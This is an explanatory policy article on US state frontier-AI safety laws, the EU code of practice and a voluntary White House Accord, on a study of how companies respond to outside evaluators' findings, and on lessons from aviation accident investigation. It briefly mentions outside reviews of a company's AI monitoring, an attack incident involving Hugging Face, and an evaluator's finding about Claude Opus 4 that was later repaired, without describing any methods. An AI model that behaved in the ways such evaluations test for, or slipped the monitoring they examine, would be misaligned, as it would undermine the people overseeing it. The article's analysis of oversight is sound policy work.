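New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The transparency report requirement in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's almost word for word, including the rule on redactions. Like California's law, the act does not require outside testing.

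The deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter. A developer must report a critical incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened, or of knowing enough to reasonably believe so. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and is exempt from public disclosure. That office's first annual summary is due from January 2028, a year after California's. Penalties rise to three million dollars for repeat violations, and large developers must share the cost of running the office.

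California and New York both considered mandatory audits and dropped them. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, describes amendments that would have required annual third-party audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law does not require these audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that New York's legislators removed an audit requirement before passing their bill, although the new office may consider further publication requirements.

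Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The other duties largely follow the earlier laws, which require no audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audits begin on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

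A compliance audit differs from a test of a model. An auditor might run no tests and only confirm that a company ran every test in its safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. But the auditor will have a legal basis for seeing internal records, which no American evaluator had in 2026. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists access, reporting, retention and publication requirements for the audits. It doesn't specify who publishes the results, or whether an auditor who disagrees with the published version may say so.

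### The European code and the White House Accord

The EU's AI Act is binding, and developers of general-purpose models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with it. The main document under the code's safety chapter is a model report, which a signatory normally sends to the European Commission's AI Office by the time it releases the model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this with California, where the public gets the report. Signatories to the EU code publish a summarised version only where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk.

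The European code goes further than the American laws on outside testing. It calls for independent evaluators to take part unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Its guideline of 20 business days for evaluation is far longer than most evaluators have had, but it applies to evaluation teams in general, so a developer could give its own staff that long and outsiders less.

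Signatories to the code also agree to give some independent evaluators free access after release and not to retaliate when they publish. A company can normally delay publication of their findings for no more than 30 business days after it learns of them, unless publication would materially increase the risk. These terms don't help an evaluator bound by an NDA before release. METR (2025) published a free template for a company safety framework that closely follows the code and includes a heading for outside assessors under post-release monitoring.

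On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reported. The accord is voluntary, so nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI counts its agreement with Transluce towards the accord, though some results under that agreement stay private, so an evaluation can apparently count even if the public never sees all of its results.

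| Rule | In effect | For the public | For officials only | Outside check required | Evaluator's right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Transparency report by release | Incidents within 15 days; summaries on internal use | No | None |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Transparency report by release | Incidents within 72 hours; summaries on internal use | No | None |
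| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027 | Transparency report before release; rules on publishing audit results from 2028 | Incidents | Yearly audit from 2028 | Unclear |
| EU code of practice | For signatories | Summaries where necessary | Full model report, normally by release | Yes, with exceptions | After release, with a normal maximum delay of 30 business days |
| White House Accord | September 29, 2026 (voluntary) | No known duty | No known duty | Pledge only | None known |

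The approaching deadlines seem to have had some effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies had updated their safety frameworks as the deadlines neared, though some still had no independent audit. But a developer can meet every American deadline in force in 2026 and still control most of the evaluation process. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), companies largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public sees.

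### What companies do with the findings

None of the three state laws clearly requires a company to respond to an evaluator. The best evidence on whether companies do so anyway comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published on November 18, 2026. They collected evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and looked for public evidence that a company or a government had acted on each serious finding.

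| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could be a credible hazard | 211 |
| Findings that also met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those, findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 |
| Of those, findings without one | 154 |

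The researchers used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide what could be a credible hazard. This is a fair choice, because a company can't easily dismiss a danger it has promised to watch for. Many of the frameworks are vague, though, so this still leaves room for judgement.

A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly connect it to the finding. The researchers found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86.0 per cent).

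The 86 per cent figure applies only to the 179 serious findings among the 1,120. The study also measured what companies had documented, which may be much less than what they had done. A headline saying that AI companies ignore 86 per cent of safety findings would therefore be wrong.

Two earlier cases show how a company's response to an outside finding can go unrecorded. Anthropic described its repair of Claude Opus 4 in the system card, but a strict reader could argue that it was responding to its own tests, not Apollo's. OpenAI said it had made fixes after METR and Redwood reviewed its monitoring, but the public didn't hear about them until October. A company may also replace the model before anyone publishes a finding about it, or conclude for good reasons that the evaluator was mistaken.

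A company's response also depends on how much time it has had. Companies had years to respond to a finding from 2023 but less than three months for one from August 2026, and some fixes require new training.

Nobody outside the companies can tell how many findings they fixed without announcing it. The public record shows that they acted on at least 14 per cent of the 179 findings. If they also quietly fixed half of the other 154, the figure would be 57 per cent, or 102 findings. The public record is still poor for an industry that presents outside testing as a reason to trust it, because customers can't rely on unannounced fixes.

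Other gaps in the evidence may make companies' responses look better than they are. The study could include only published findings, so it missed any that a developer blocked or a government agency withheld, as NIST did in 2024. A documented response also doesn't prove that the problem is gone. Checking that takes a retest, such as the one Apollo did on Opus 4, and few of the cases described here had one.

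Governments did little better than companies. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, about 19 per cent, and only one of those cases involved binding action. They conclude that formal duties to respond, fix problems and follow up, like those in other industries, could make companies act more consistently.

### How aviation handles findings

The Belfer Center study compares evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Illinois' audits most resemble financial audits, in which a company hires an outside firm to check its claims. Aviation is a more useful comparison for an event like the Hugging Face attack, because aviation investigators work for the public and publish what they find.

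The international rules for investigating air accidents are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation. The country where an accident happened normally investigates it, and its investigators have unhampered access to the wreckage, the flight recorders and other relevant material. Within 30 days, they send a preliminary report to the other countries involved and, for larger aircraft, to the UN's aviation agency. They should publish the final report within a year if they can. If they can't, they publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

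Countries with a stake in the case, such as the one where the manufacturer is based, may comment on the draft, normally within 60 days, but they can't veto it. If the investigators reject a comment, the country can ask them to attach it to the report so that readers see the disagreement.

When the National Transportation Safety Board investigates an airline accident in the United States, the aircraft maker and the airline usually supply experts to help establish the facts. To take part, they must agree not to release information about the investigation without the board's approval. In AI evaluations, by contrast, the company being examined usually decides what the investigator may release.

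Annex 13 also addresses the kind of silence the Belfer study found. A country that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to explain what it has done or plans to do, or why it will do nothing. If AI companies had a similar duty, Casper and his co-authors could have compared 179 answers instead of searching for evidence that the companies had acted.

METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face incident came out within weeks, while many crash investigations take more than a year. But the two organisations had far less access, and far less control over the text, than crash investigators have.

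The comparison works less well for tests before release, which are more like the certification of a new aircraft. There, the manufacturer shares a great deal of confidential data with a regulator, and the public sees little of it. So aviation doesn't show that everything should be public. But passengers can accept that secrecy partly because the regulator can refuse to certify the plane. In the cases described here, no outside evaluator had comparable power to stop a model's release.

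### The case against stricter rules

Stricter rules would cost money and, more importantly, take up the time of evaluators, who are already scarce. If every large developer needed 20 days of outside testing for each new model, the few dozen organisations that do this work might have to choose between superficial tests and long delays. Because of this shortage, California's committee proposed waiting more than four years before audits began. Small developers would find the expense hardest to bear, which is presumably why SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for companies with large revenues. That threshold reduces the burden on small developers but doesn't increase the number of evaluators.

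Companies also have reason to fear leaks. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a practical tension between evaluators' need for access and developers' need to keep their systems private. California's legislators kept incident reports out of public records partly because the details could threaten public safety.

Evaluators have test methods to protect too. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), OpenAI offers to keep none of evaluators' data if they request it and it is technically feasible. A law that forced evaluators to publish their full methods would undo that protection.

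These are good arguments against publishing everything immediately, but they don't justify letting a company decide alone and without a time limit. Publication can be delayed temporarily, as it is for an unfixed security hole, and the European code normally limits the delay to 30 business days.

The most difficult objection to making developers publish every bad result is that it gives them a reason to look for fewer. They could shorten their tests, avoid the most critical evaluators, or tell staff to discuss worrying results only by phone. Their lawyers might advise against commissioning a test because a written warning could become evidence in a lawsuit. Elon Musk made a similar argument about tests by competitors.

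No study of AI companies shows how strong this effect would be. SB 53 gives some reason for concern because each developer writes the framework that determines which assessments it has to summarise, so a company could reduce what it must publish by promising less. A required minimum set of tests would make this harder, but legislators would have to choose the tests while researchers still disagree about how to measure many of the dangers.

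Aviation reduces the problem by separating confidential reports from public ones. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and in most cases they gain some protection from penalties. Accident investigators publish their conclusions but protect the cockpit voice recordings, partly so that crews will keep speaking freely. An AI law could similarly shield a company's early internal tests while requiring it to publish any serious finding that an outsider has confirmed.

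The companies prefer to keep more discretion. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and says they may help build confidence in a developer's claims. Critics of the companies also have doubts about mandatory testing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. A company that passed an easy test could use the result as a defence after something went wrong.

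*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), by contrast, calls for guaranteed publication and quarterly public reports from evaluators who work inside companies. Besides speeding up publication, a regular schedule makes it hard for a company to choose a quiet week to release bad news, and readers will notice when a report doesn't appear.

A narrower rule would avoid many of the objections. Legislators could leave the amount of testing alone and only require companies to answer any serious outside finding publicly within 90 days, as countries do in aviation. The answer could be a few sentences long and leave out how the weakness worked. Answering would cost far less than an audit and reveal few secrets, but companies would still have a reason to avoid testing altogether.
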